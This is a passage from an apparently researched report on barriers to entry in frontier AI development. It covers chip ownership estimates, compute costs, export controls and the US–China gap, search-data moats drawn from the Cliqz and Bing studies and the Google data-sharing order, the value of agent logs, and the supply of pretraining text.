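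Denain and Wu suggest that followers spend less because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. If so, followers should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, so the evidence from three companies is inconclusive. Epoch AI is sceptical that copying helps small laboratories much. Both Chinese companies still spent far more on experiments than on final runs, and the leaders can also copy from the followers, especially when the followers publish their models. The $10 billion is therefore the cost of working at the leaders' scale, and a company that can copy enough from the leaders may come close to the frontier for less.

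### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives estimates of the chips, owned or rented, that five American laboratories were using for research, training and serving users at the end of 2025. The last column shows how long the reference run would take if a laboratory stopped all other work and used all its chips at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed.

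| Laboratory | H100-equivalents, median estimate | 90% interval | Days for the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 17 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 18 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 24 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 29 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 47 |

The new estimates agree with the more tentative ones Epoch AI published in May, when it put OpenAI at about 1.7 million, Anthropic at 1 million or more and xAI at 600,000 to 700,000.

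OpenAI's figure is the best supported. The company disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this capacity into a number of chips using the specifications of Nvidia's main products and assumptions about which of them OpenAI had. As a check, it divided the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by plausible hourly prices and got a similar answer.

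The evidence on Anthropic's compute is conflicting. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. These figures could both be right if Anthropic added most of its chips late in the year, but the memo is one company's guess about a rival. Epoch AI had firmer evidence for part of the total, about 500,000 H100-equivalents at one Amazon site in Indiana.

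The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta depend on how their parent companies divide their chips among different uses. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but it says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs search, advertising and other products. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought Meta used about half of its chips to select the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram.

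Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains how Epoch AI calculates the intervals. The researchers choose a range of plausible values for each uncertain quantity, such as the mix of chips or the share that goes to the laboratory. A program then draws a value from every range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results. The interval is only as reliable as the ranges, and Epoch AI admits to some guesswork in choosing them. The unit, the H100-equivalent, is also imperfect because it counts only rated 8-bit operations and ignores differences in memory and in the connections between chips, which can matter a great deal in training.

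The five medians total 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. If the delay is three months, 16 million were working and the five laboratories had 38% of them; if it is six months, only 12 million were working and they had 51%. Epoch AI's conclusion that the five probably had less than half of the world's AI compute is therefore likely but not certain. The figures exclude the chips on which cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add about 25% to each of those two companies' totals.

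The table leaves out two of the six frontier developers, Moonshot and Alibaba, because Epoch AI began with the American companies it knew best.

Among companies that already have hundreds of thousands of chips, having more has not reliably produced a better model. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 but led the ECI the following September. Meta had more compute than xAI but scored slightly lower.

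### What stands between money and chips

An investor who raised $10 billion tomorrow could not have 300,000 chips running next month. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that no on-demand capacity was left for any type of AI chip, and that companies with chips were keeping them even as prices rose. Memory, fibre-optic cable, data centre space and gas turbines had also become more expensive, so building a new data centre would not avoid the shortage.

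Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre sales between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026). The largest owners of Nvidia chips are Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. A newcomer that wants many chips soon will probably have to rent them from one of these companies or from a specialist such as CoreWeave.

The leaders have also reserved much future capacity. Dina reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had agreed to buy $518 billion of compute under contracts it largely could not cancel. After the public filing in October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the company's commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. Such contracts give a cloud company the confidence to build. A newcomer without customers can hardly make a promise of that size, so it has to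 pay in advance or find a guarantor.

The guarantor is often the cloud company. InterCapital, an investment firm, describes an April 2026 agreement in which Amazon promised to invest up to $25 billion in new Anthropic equity, on top of the $8 billion it had already invested, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Amazon's accounts also mention a credit facility that becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon delivers the compute. These arrangements let a young company obtain chips it could not have paid for from revenue, but they also give cloud companies a say in which companies can try to build frontier AI.

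Many compute suppliers also compete with their customers. Google sells compute to Anthropic and OpenAI while its own Gemini models compete with theirs, and xAI rents one of its data centres to Anthropic. Cloud companies have so far been willing to supply competitors that pay well, but there is little evidence on whether they would supply a small newcomer when chips are scarce.

### The gap between American and Chinese developers

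American law also limits what Chinese developers can buy. According to the American Action Forum, a policy institute, the United States restricted advanced chips, then worked with the Netherlands and Japan from 2022 to restrict the machines that make them, and has more recently extended the controls to computing that foreign customers rent over the internet. TIME reports that Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on chips.

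The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how the US government reopened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in January 2026, while members of Congress were trying to restrict remote access. According to TIME, the new rules could let Chinese companies buy 890,000 H200s, more than twice the number of chips that Chinese manufacturers were likely to make that year. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same rated speed, so 890,000 of them would provide slightly less compute than Meta's laboratory had at the end of 2025.

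Estimates of the gap between the United States and China differ widely, partly because they measure different things. The largest estimated gap is in the production of new chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, and that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. The Hudson Institute, which cites these figures, concludes that Huawei's output is 1% to 2% of America's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly concludes that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output.

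Chip production exaggerates the gap between American and Chinese developers, though, because Chinese developers don't depend on Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI, found that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that China has about 15% of the total stock of compute and that countries other than China and the United States have 10%. That leaves the United States with about 75%, five times China's share. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one. Investment suggests a ratio closer to five to one. Rhodium Group, in *Examining China's AI Financing*, expects Chinese companies to invest $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026 and puts China's buildout at 15% to 20% of the American level.

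The best current estimate is that American developers can use between five and nine times as much compute as Chinese developers. If China had 15% of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably working at the end of 2025, its companies had 2.4 million in total. OpenAI alone had 1.7 million, so each Chinese developer has much less than the leading American ones, unless one of them has most of China's supply. If the United States completely stopped chip exports and smuggling to China, the ratio would slowly move towards the far larger ratio for chip production.

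The controls also raise the price of the chips that do get through. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that they make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress calculated that Chinese laboratories with unrestricted access to Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) could match American training clusters by spending about 50% more. At those rates, the reference run would cost a Chinese developer $2.1 billion to $3.3 billion instead of $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion. A large company could pay that. Alibaba, for example, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings. Quantity is the harder constraint, because companies can't get chips that the law keeps out of the country by paying more.

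Liang's remark about money may also be less true now than it was in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Companies with so little revenue depend on investors or on profits from other businesses, and would struggle to keep up even if the controls were lifted.

### Economies of scale and market tipping

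High costs favour large companies when a company can spread them over many customers. A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, so the average cost per user falls as it gains users. Korinek and Vipra based their case for growing concentration on this. They also warned that the market could tip, meaning that a small lead would grow until one company had nearly all the customers. Compute is one way this could happen, because the leader can spend its revenue on more chips, use them to build a better model, and earn more revenue from that model.

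Epoch AI's breakdown of expenses fits the first part of the argument. For every dollar of revenue in 2025, Anthropic spent $0.91 on R&D compute, MiniMax $2.68 and Z.ai $6.78. The less revenue a company had, the more it spent on R&D compute relative to that revenue.

The cost of serving users limits the advantage, however. If a company spends a share c of its revenue on serving users and has other costs of F, it breaks even when revenue reaches

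R = F/(1 − c).

In 2025, Anthropic spent 60% of its revenue on serving users (c = 0.6) and had $7 billion of other costs, so it needed $17.5 billion of revenue to break even and had $4.5 billion. If c were close to zero, as it is for most software, about $7 billion would have been enough. By the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $30 billion a year, and Mowshowitz found that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. A newcomer with the same c and $10 billion of other costs would need $25 billion of revenue, or investors willing to cover the difference for years. These accounts show no sign that size makes serving users cheaper. Z.ai spent 33% of its revenue on serving users and MiniMax 72%, with Anthropic in between, and differences in what they sell probably explain more of this variation than size does.

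The evidence for tipping is weaker. OpenAI and probably Anthropic have been growing their compute faster than the world as a whole. OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. But compute and revenue were not enough for OpenAI to keep the lead it had in 2023. Anthropic caught up while spending less than half as much on cloud computing, and the number of developers within six months of the frontier has not fallen since 2024.

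The best argument against Korinek and Vipra is that the leading laboratories don't control most of the compute. If 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, the five richest laboratories didn't control about 10 million of them. The reference run would need only 1% to 3% of those 10 million for a few months, and anyone with enough capital could in principle rent them.

In practice, other people are using these chips. Some run recommendation systems or open-weight models, others train models of images, proteins and robots, and many are in data centres too small for a frontier run. To get them, a newcomer has to outbid the current users or wait for new capacity. A rich company could outbid them. At twice the contract price of March 2026, the reference run would cost $3.3 billion, and other spending on compute would rise from $10 billion to $20 billion. Waiting is cheaper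 but takes longer, and the leaders' stocks of compute grow fourfold in a year.

The shortage of compute therefore keeps out universities, most start-ups and most governments, none of which can find $10 billion a year. It explains much less well why the richest technology companies are absent. Microsoft and Amazon own more chips than most frontier developers use, but neither has a model within a year of the frontier on the ECI. Nvidia, which designs the chips, was 17 months behind in September 2026. These companies could get the chips, but they might have chosen to sell compute instead of using it, or they might lack the data or know-how to use it well.

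## Testing whether user data protects incumbents

Companies that can afford the chips might still lack data that is hard to buy, most obviously an incumbent's records of what its users do. An incumbent has a data moat if these records give it a lasting advantage because rivals cannot obtain them. Economists developed this idea for search engines, online shops and social networks before chatbots became popular, and the best evidence comes from search.

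### The feedback loop

Each search leaves a record of what someone typed and which result they clicked. The search engine uses these records to rank its results better, which attracts more users, who leave more records. If this loop is strong, a company that gets ahead early can stay ahead of a rival with better engineers.

The strength of the loop can be written as a single number. Suppose a search engine gains 100 users for some unrelated reason, and their data improves the results enough to attract another 100g users. Those users' data then attracts 100g² more, and so on. If g is below 1, the total gain is

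100(1 + g + g² + …) = 100/(1 − g).

With g = 0.5, the engine ends up with 200 extra users. With g = 0.01, it ends up with 101, and the loop hardly matters. If g is 1 or more, the gains don't shrink from one round to the next and the market tips towards one company.

For g to be large, the data has to be exclusive, since rivals with the same data could make the same improvements. Returns to data must not diminish too early, or an incumbent's billionth record will add almost nothing. Users also have to care enough about quality to switch services.

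Daniel Rubinfeld and Michal Gal made the case for exclusivity in *Access Barriers to Big Data* (2017), arguing that technical, legal and behavioural obstacles can stop a rival from collecting, storing, analysing or using data. Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller (2021) modelled the effect on innovation. As Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues summarise their argument in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025), user data makes innovation cheaper. A small company with better technology could spend heavily on a superior product, but the dominant company could use its data to copy it at lower cost. Investors foresee this and don't fund the small company, so the dominant company has little reason to innovate either.

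David Evans and Richard Schmalensee disputed this kind of reasoning in *Debunking the "Network Effects" Bogeyman* (2017). People can use several services at once, and a loop that helped a company grow can speed up its decline when users start to leave, as happened to MySpace. Geoffrey Manne and Dirk Auer, whom Abbott and Marar quote at length, add that Google overtook Yahoo, and TikTok grew to compete with Instagram, despite starting with far fewer users. They also object to calling data a barrier at all, arguing that if a company uses data to improve its product, treating the improvement as a barrier amounts to treating competition as a barrier.

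The examples show that challengers can overcome the loop, but because they are all successes, they don't show how many challengers failed for lack of data. Whether data counts as a barrier matters to regulators, but the number of companies depends on the size of g.

### What more data does for a search engine

To isolate the effect of user data, Klein and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine, which kept its algorithm and its index of web pages fixed and changed only the amount of data about past searches. Comparing Google with a smaller search engine would not isolate this effect, because Google has more engineers as well as more data. In April 2020, Cliqz produced results at 12 levels of data, from everything it had down to 0.1%. For each level, it multiplied each count of past clicks by the chosen fraction and rounded down. If users had clicked a link ten times after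 a particular query, the algorithm received a count of five clicks at the 50% level, one at 10% and none at 1%.

The test covered 5,000 queries, 1,000 from each of five popularity groups. Nearly 600 people rated the results for 493 of the queries at five of the data levels, using a seven-point scale and without knowing which search engine had produced the results.

| Queries, from most to least popular | Average searches a week | Share of traffic | Did quality still rise at Cliqz's full data? |
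|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | Hardly |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | Hardly |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | Hardly |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | Yes |
| Remaining 75% | 1.0 | 56% | Yes |

For the three more popular groups of queries, Cliqz needed only about 20% of its data to reach its best quality, and its results were about as good as Google's. For the two rarer groups, which made up 74% of traffic, Cliqz's results were much worse and were still improving when it used all its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones. The researchers also measured how many of Cliqz's top five results matched Google's and found the same pattern at all 12 levels.

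This is strong evidence that data matters to a small search engine, because nothing else changed. The experiment may understate the effect, since Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller amounts of data. But it could not show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with Google's data.

The 74% describes the problem a small entrant faces and would be too high for Google. A query counted as rare if people in Cliqz's sample searched for it about once a week, and a query that appeared once in that sample could be common at Google. In an earlier study of several hundred billion searches from two large engines, He and colleagues (2017) found that popular queries made up most searches.

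Klein and colleagues also describe a trial by Lei, Chen and Sen at a smaller Chinese search engine that had been getting data from the market leader. When the engine stopped using that data for some of its users, the share of search suggestions they clicked fell by 4.6%. The smaller engine could adjust its algorithm in this trial, so the result is closer to what would happen if a company lost access to a rival's data.

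*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019), by Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, studied Amazon's weekly sales forecasts. A longer sales history for a product made the forecasts more accurate, though each extra week helped less than the one before. Data on more products of the same kind mostly did not help. A shop with ten times as many products as its rival may therefore be no better at predicting the sales of any one of them.

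### Whether better results win users

Even if Google's data would improve a rival's results, users might not switch. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, using a browser extension to record the searches of 2,354 American desktop users. When they made Google users choose a search engine, 1.2% chose Microsoft's Bing. They offered other Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% accepted. When participants could choose freely afterwards, 33% of those who had switched stayed with Bing. Many people had apparently underestimated Bing because they had never used it.

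For some of the people offered $10, the extension reversed the order of Bing's results. These people rated Bing's quality lower, but its market share in the group fell by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points. The true effect could be anything from zero to about 9 points.

To find out what more data would do for Bing, Allcott and colleagues turned to Microsoft's internal search logs. They followed new queries from their first appearance and measured how the click-through rate, the share of searches in which someone clicks a result, changed as searches accumulated. Their fitted curve is

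r(n) = α + β(n^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

where n is the number of past searches for the query. The estimates are α = 0.181, the rate for a new query, β = 0.0056 and θ = 0.946. Because θ is close to 1, the curve is almost logarithmic, and each doubling of the data adds roughly half a percentage point.

The researchers calculated that access to Google's data would raise Bing's average click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. Their formula gives about 25.5% for a ninefold increase in data, which is the increase Bing's 11% market share implies, but the gain is small either way. In their simulation, this improvement left Google's market share at 88.9%. Even if every user knew the exact quality of both search engines, sharing the data would have lowered Google's share by less than half a percentage point. They found that the feedback from data strengthened the effects of other changes by only about 1%,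 which corresponds to a g of about 0.01.

Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative. It uses new queries to predict what happens with established ones, and it covers only desktop searches. Their estimate of a weak response to quality is also uncertain, but when they repeated the simulation with the strongest response their data allowed, sharing data still had only a minor effect.

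### Why the two search studies are compatible

Klein and colleagues found that data matters a great deal, while Allcott and colleagues found that sharing it would change little. Both findings can be right because the two teams studied companies of very different sizes and measured different outcomes.

When returns to data are logarithmic, a company's disadvantage depends on how many times it must double its data to catch up. Bing would need about three doublings to match the whole market's data, while a newcomer with a thousandth of that data would need ten. On the curve from Bing's logs, going from one search to 5,000 raises the click-through rate for a query by 6.1 points, but going from 300 to 1,900 raises it by only 1.5. Cliqz was near the beginning of this curve for most of its traffic, and Bing is much further along.

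Cliqz's results also measure only quality. Allcott and colleagues went on to estimate how quality affects market share, and most of the effect of data disappears at that step. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) cites a finding that fits both studies. Microsoft's Edge browser uses Bing by default on Windows computers, and the extra searches helped Microsoft improve Bing until it was nearly as good as Google on desktops. Yet Bing still had only 11% of the desktop market that Allcott and colleagues studied.

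So a lack of user data can stop a small search engine from becoming good, but it explains little of Google's lead over the second-largest search engine. A newcomer needs both the data and a way to get people to try its product. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

### The order to share Google's data

An American court has ordered Google to share some of this data. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, largely by paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the exclusive default. He found that the extra searches from these deals had allowed Google "to persistently widen the data moat".

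The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to give qualified competitors, at marginal cost, information about its index and the user data behind two of its models, GLUE and RankEmbed. The index information includes each page's address, when Google first saw and last visited it, and a spam score. Google must share the user data at least twice, but it can keep its algorithms and ranking signals. Competitors may use the data for search engines or generative AI products, so AI companies could benefit. Competitors can also license Google's search results for up to 40% of their American queries in the first year, and for a declining share over the next four years.

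The court still allows Google to pay for default placement, though no longer on exclusive terms. In *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae*, Cooper, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) argue that this will defeat the purpose of data sharing, because a monopolist earns more from each default than a newcomer would and so can always bid more. A newcomer with good data but no users will then stay small. They propose letting Google pay for defaults on only a fraction of devices. The simulations by Allcott and colleagues support the view that defaults matter more than data. Making Bing the default on every browser would cut Google's share by 39 points, but it would also leave users worse off by about $73 a year each, because many would stay with a search engine they like less.

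The Justice Department defends the data-sharing order but agrees that it isn't enough, and it wants the appeals court to reconsider a ban on payments. It also asks why Google paid $26 billion a year for defaults if rivals had no chance of winning them. That is a fair point about the value of the defaults, but Google may have been paying mainly for advertising revenue, so the sum is weak evidence of the data's value.

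Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to suspend its duty to share data, according to MLex's *Google seeks partial stay of judgment in US DOJ's search monopoly lawsuit* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate* describes its argument that it could not take the data back if it won. Mehta refused in May because sharing was still months away, but he left Google free to ask again, according to his order as quoted in MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). The two sides have since asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The appeals court could therefore still change the order before it has much effect.

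The European Union has gone further on paper. In July 2026, it adopted binding rules that require Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines and with AI chatbots that search the web (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). Google tried to remove more than 90% of unique queries first, but failed (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). If the Cliqz experiment is a good guide, those queries are the most valuable part of the data for a small rival. They are also the hardest to anonymise, because an unusual search is more likely to identify the person who made it. Google has appealed on privacy grounds (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*).

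### What carries over to AI models

Competition authorities worry that something similar could happen in AI. According to Abbott and Marar, the US Federal Trade Commission's theory is that public training data will become scarce while large technology companies keep collecting data from users of their other services. These companies could then train better models and refuse to share the data with rivals.

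Abbott and Marar reply that data is not a barrier now and probably won't become one. Newcomers can use free datasets, buy from data brokers, or license material from its owners, who earn more by selling to many developers than to one. OpenAI built the most popular chatbot without owning a search engine or social network, while companies with far more user data followed. Abbott and Marar also argue that having the right data matters more than having a lot of it. In their example, a facial recognition system for a diverse city works better when trained on 100,000 varied faces than on a million faces of one race or sex.

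Abbott and Marar's best evidence is OpenAI's early success, which shows that a developer could reach the frontier without a platform's user data. Their figures on competition are less convincing. ChatGPT had 61.3% of chatbot use in December 2025 and Google's Gemini had 14.6%. Those shares could just as well be an early stage of a new data moat. Some of the successful entrants they cite, such as Perplexity, built on another company's model, and others make only images or video. Abbott and Marar also accept that feedback from a larger group of users may improve a model.

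Much of this disagreement comes from using the word "data" for two different things. Behavioural data, such as a click, is evidence of what one person wanted from one query, and it helps mainly with that query and similar ones. A textbook or a well-written program can teach a model patterns that it later applies to questions nobody has asked before. A language model can often answer a rare question well without any record of earlier users asking it, so the rare queries that held Cliqz back are a much smaller problem for an AI developer.

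Search logs can still help a chatbot find good web pages, so the American order may be useful to AI companies. The logs are much less useful for teaching a model to write software or prove theorems. Text that teaches these skills, such as textbooks, doesn't create the same loop, because gaining chatbot users doesn't give a developer more of it. Whether newcomers can obtain enough text is a separate question of supply and price.

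Chatbot conversations show what people ask for and which answers satisfy them, and only the company that runs the chatbot has all of them. If this data created a strong feedback loop, in which more users lead to better models and better models attract more users, ChatGPT's popularity should have protected OpenAI's 2023 lead, but it did not. Microsoft also fits the data-moat argument poorly. It has Bing's search logs, and its Copilot had 12.6% of chatbot use in December 2025, but its own models are more than a year behind the frontier. More user data alone would probably not have made Microsoft a frontier developer.

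### Records of people working with AI agents

AI agents could restart the loop because their logs contain more than a click or a conversation. An agent's log can include the original request, every step the agent took (such as editing files, running programs or searching the web), the user's corrections and whether the user accepted the result. A good log therefore supplies both tasks and scores for reinforcement learning. A lesson from one job may also help with others. If an agent learns from one user's correction to check a spreadsheet for hidden rows, it can do so for every later customer.

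These logs are less exclusive than they seem. Business customers may forbid a developer to train on their work. A company that sells a coding tool built on several developers' models may hold logs from all of them. Customers could also sell records of their own work to a newcomer. Developers that are behind can train on the outputs of a leading developer's agent, although they would not see how its users reacted.

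The most important unknown is how quickly the returns fall off. The best test would repeat the Cliqz experiment by training the same model with the same method on different fractions of a developer's logs, but only the developers have the data to do it. As a rough illustration, suppose one developer has 16 times as many logs as another (four doublings). If each doubling adds a month of progress, the logs alone put the smaller developer four months behind, which is most of the six months that separate a frontier developer from the rest. If each doubling adds only a week, the gap is four weeks.

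The value of user data probably differs by type of work. In programming, a developer can generate tasks and check the answers automatically, which replaces much of what it would otherwise learn from users. In law, management or design, work often can't be checked automatically, and a professional's decision to accept or rewrite it may be the best signal available. A newcomer can pay professionals for these judgements, but an incumbent gets them from customers who pay to use the product.

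AI users also seem more responsive to quality than search engine users. A company that pays for an agent can compare several on its own work, and a software team can often change models without changing its tools. This responsiveness would make g larger for a developer that is already ahead, but it would also let a newcomer with a better model win customers quickly. Long contracts, or agents that depend on years of a customer's stored files and preferences, would favour the incumbent.

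So far, the leaders' logs have not given them a clear advantage on office work. On Artificial Analysis' work tasks, Moonshot's best model is only 10 points behind Anthropic's. Surge AI's tax test shows a larger gap, but its strict marking makes small differences look large. If agent logs did protect the leaders, their lead would probably grow first in work that only experienced people can judge, while followers kept pace in mathematics and programming. This would also strengthen the advantage of developers with the most compute, because collecting many logs requires enough compute to serve many users.

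## Testing whether training data can be bought, made or generated

A newcomer without user logs still needs text for pretraining and tasks for reinforcement learning. There is enough free text for a training run as large as the reference run if the developer uses it more than once. Good tasks cost more, though much less than compute. Data is hardest to get for work that only an experienced person can judge.

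### How much text the reference run needs

If a developer uses r training tokens for each parameter, C ≈ 6ND becomes

D = √(rC/6).

With r = 20 and C = 10^27, this gives the 58 trillion tokens mentioned earlier, for a model of 2.9 trillion parameters.

Developers rarely use this ratio for models they release, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) points out. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers train them on more text, which researchers call overtraining. With compute fixed, the amount of text grows with the square root of the number of tokens per parameter, so five times as many tokens per parameter takes only 2.2 times as much text.

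Mixture-of-experts models need even more text. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Only the parameters a token passes through (the active ones) count towards N in the compute formula. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, or about 670 for each active parameter.

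| Design | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens for the reference run | Distinct tokens if the developer uses each four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's ratio | 20 | 58 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Fivefold overtraining | 100 | 129 trillion | 32 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio | 670 | 335 trillion | 84 trillion |

Mixture-of-experts models use compute more efficiently but need more training text. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that as the number of experts grows, the best use of a fixed compute budget is a model with fewer active parameters and more training text. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), models that used a smaller fraction of their parameters for each token reached a lower loss at every compute budget.

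The 335 trillion figure is probably too high for a real run, because it assumes that DeepSeek's ratio would still make sense with a hundred times the compute and that all the compute goes into pretraining. If half went into reinforcement learning, the figure would fall to 237 trillion. A developer that is short of text can also make more of the model active for each token, which reduces the text it needs but uses compute less efficiently. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) finds that activating more of the model preserves reasoning ability when data is limited.

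### How much usable text exists

The standard estimate of the supply comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues' *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024). They estimated that Google's index covers 250 billion web pages with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and that a token takes up about four bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated the total at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is low quality. Based on earlier filtering experiments, they judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of web text after removing duplicates. If the usable share is a quarter, that leaves about 130 trillion tokens.

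Epoch AI puts the effective stock at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That figure already allows for using good text more than once, so it should be compared with the third column of the table, and the 130 trillion tokens of distinct text with the last. At Chinchilla's ratio, the reference run fits easily within either stock. At DeepSeek's ratio, it would take about two-thirds of the distinct text on one comparison and slightly more than the whole effective stock on the other.

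A newcomer can download Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, though not Google's index. *DataComp-LM* (2024) extracted 240 trillion unfiltered tokens from the part of Common Crawl collected before 2023. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) released 30 trillion filtered tokens in almost 200 languages, including 16 trillion in English. They believe it is the largest multilingual collection that anyone can use. FineWeb, a well-known alternative from Hugging Face, has about 22 trillion tokens. The two totals can't simply be added together, because both collections draw on Common Crawl.

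Four passes over HPLT 3.0 would supply 120 trillion tokens, which is twice what the reference run needs at Chinchilla's ratio and nearly enough for fivefold overtraining, but only about a third of what it would need at DeepSeek's ratio. When native or fluent speakers checked samples in 23 languages by hand, they found stray menus, truncated sentences and similar flaws in roughly 29% to 43% of the English documents. A newcomer would have to clean the text further, which would leave less of it.

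Villalobos and colleagues also projected that developers would use up the whole stock by a median date of 2028, or a year earlier with fivefold overtraining. They assumed that the largest training sets, which held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, would keep growing 2.4-fold a year. That trend implies about 58 trillion tokens in 2026, well above DeepSeek's 33 trillion. The leading American developers may use more, but they don't publish their token counts.

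Running out of public text would not by itself keep newcomers out. It would affect every developer, but the leaders first, because they have the most compute to train on text. Followers could then catch up on text while the leaders looked for other training data.

### Using the same text several times

The assumption of four passes comes from a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues. As *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* summarises it, training on the same text for up to four passes was nearly as good as training on new text, but the benefit of further passes shrank quickly.

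In the earlier example, a rival with a tenth of the reference run's text could not catch up at any level of compute. If four passes over that text count as four times as much text, the rival's data penalty falls from 0.045 to 0.027. With the same compute as the reference run, its total penalty would be 0.043, compared with the reference run's 0.042, and it could catch up by using about a third more compute.

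The evidence for this comes from much smaller models. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) tested models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and 3 billion distinct tokens, and warns that mixture-of-experts models may behave differently. This is a serious gap because those models need the most text.

Developers can get more out of repeated text by changing the training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied training with only 200 million tokens of web text but no limit on compute. With the usual method, too many passes over the text made the model worse, because it began to memorise it. They applied a much stronger penalty on large parameter values and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well. In a test with mathematical text,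 their method did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion.

Those are large gains, but 200 million tokens is about 1/290,000 of what the reference run needs at Chinchilla's ratio. Kim and colleagues predict that the advantage will last at larger scales, but nobody has published a test near frontier scale.

### Licences, blocked crawlers and lawsuits

Website owners have become less willing to let AI developers copy their text. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within a year, owners had barred AI crawlers from about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web dataset, and from at least 28% of the text in its most actively maintained sources. In July 2025, the internet company Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites.

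Blocking crawlers doesn't remove existing copies. Oepen and colleagues built HPLT 3.0 partly from pages that the Internet Archive collected between 2012 and 2020. A newcomer therefore loses mainly recent text, which matters for current events and new software but much less for learning to write or reason.

A newcomer may have to pay for recent text. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google had agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year. Twenty licences at that price would cost $1.2 billion a year, or 12% of the $10 billion entry budget. Earlier developers got much of this material free, so the cost is a barrier in Stigler's sense, though a fairly small one next to compute. Abbott and Marar are right that a newcomer can usually buy data, though an owner that competes in AI might refuse to sell.

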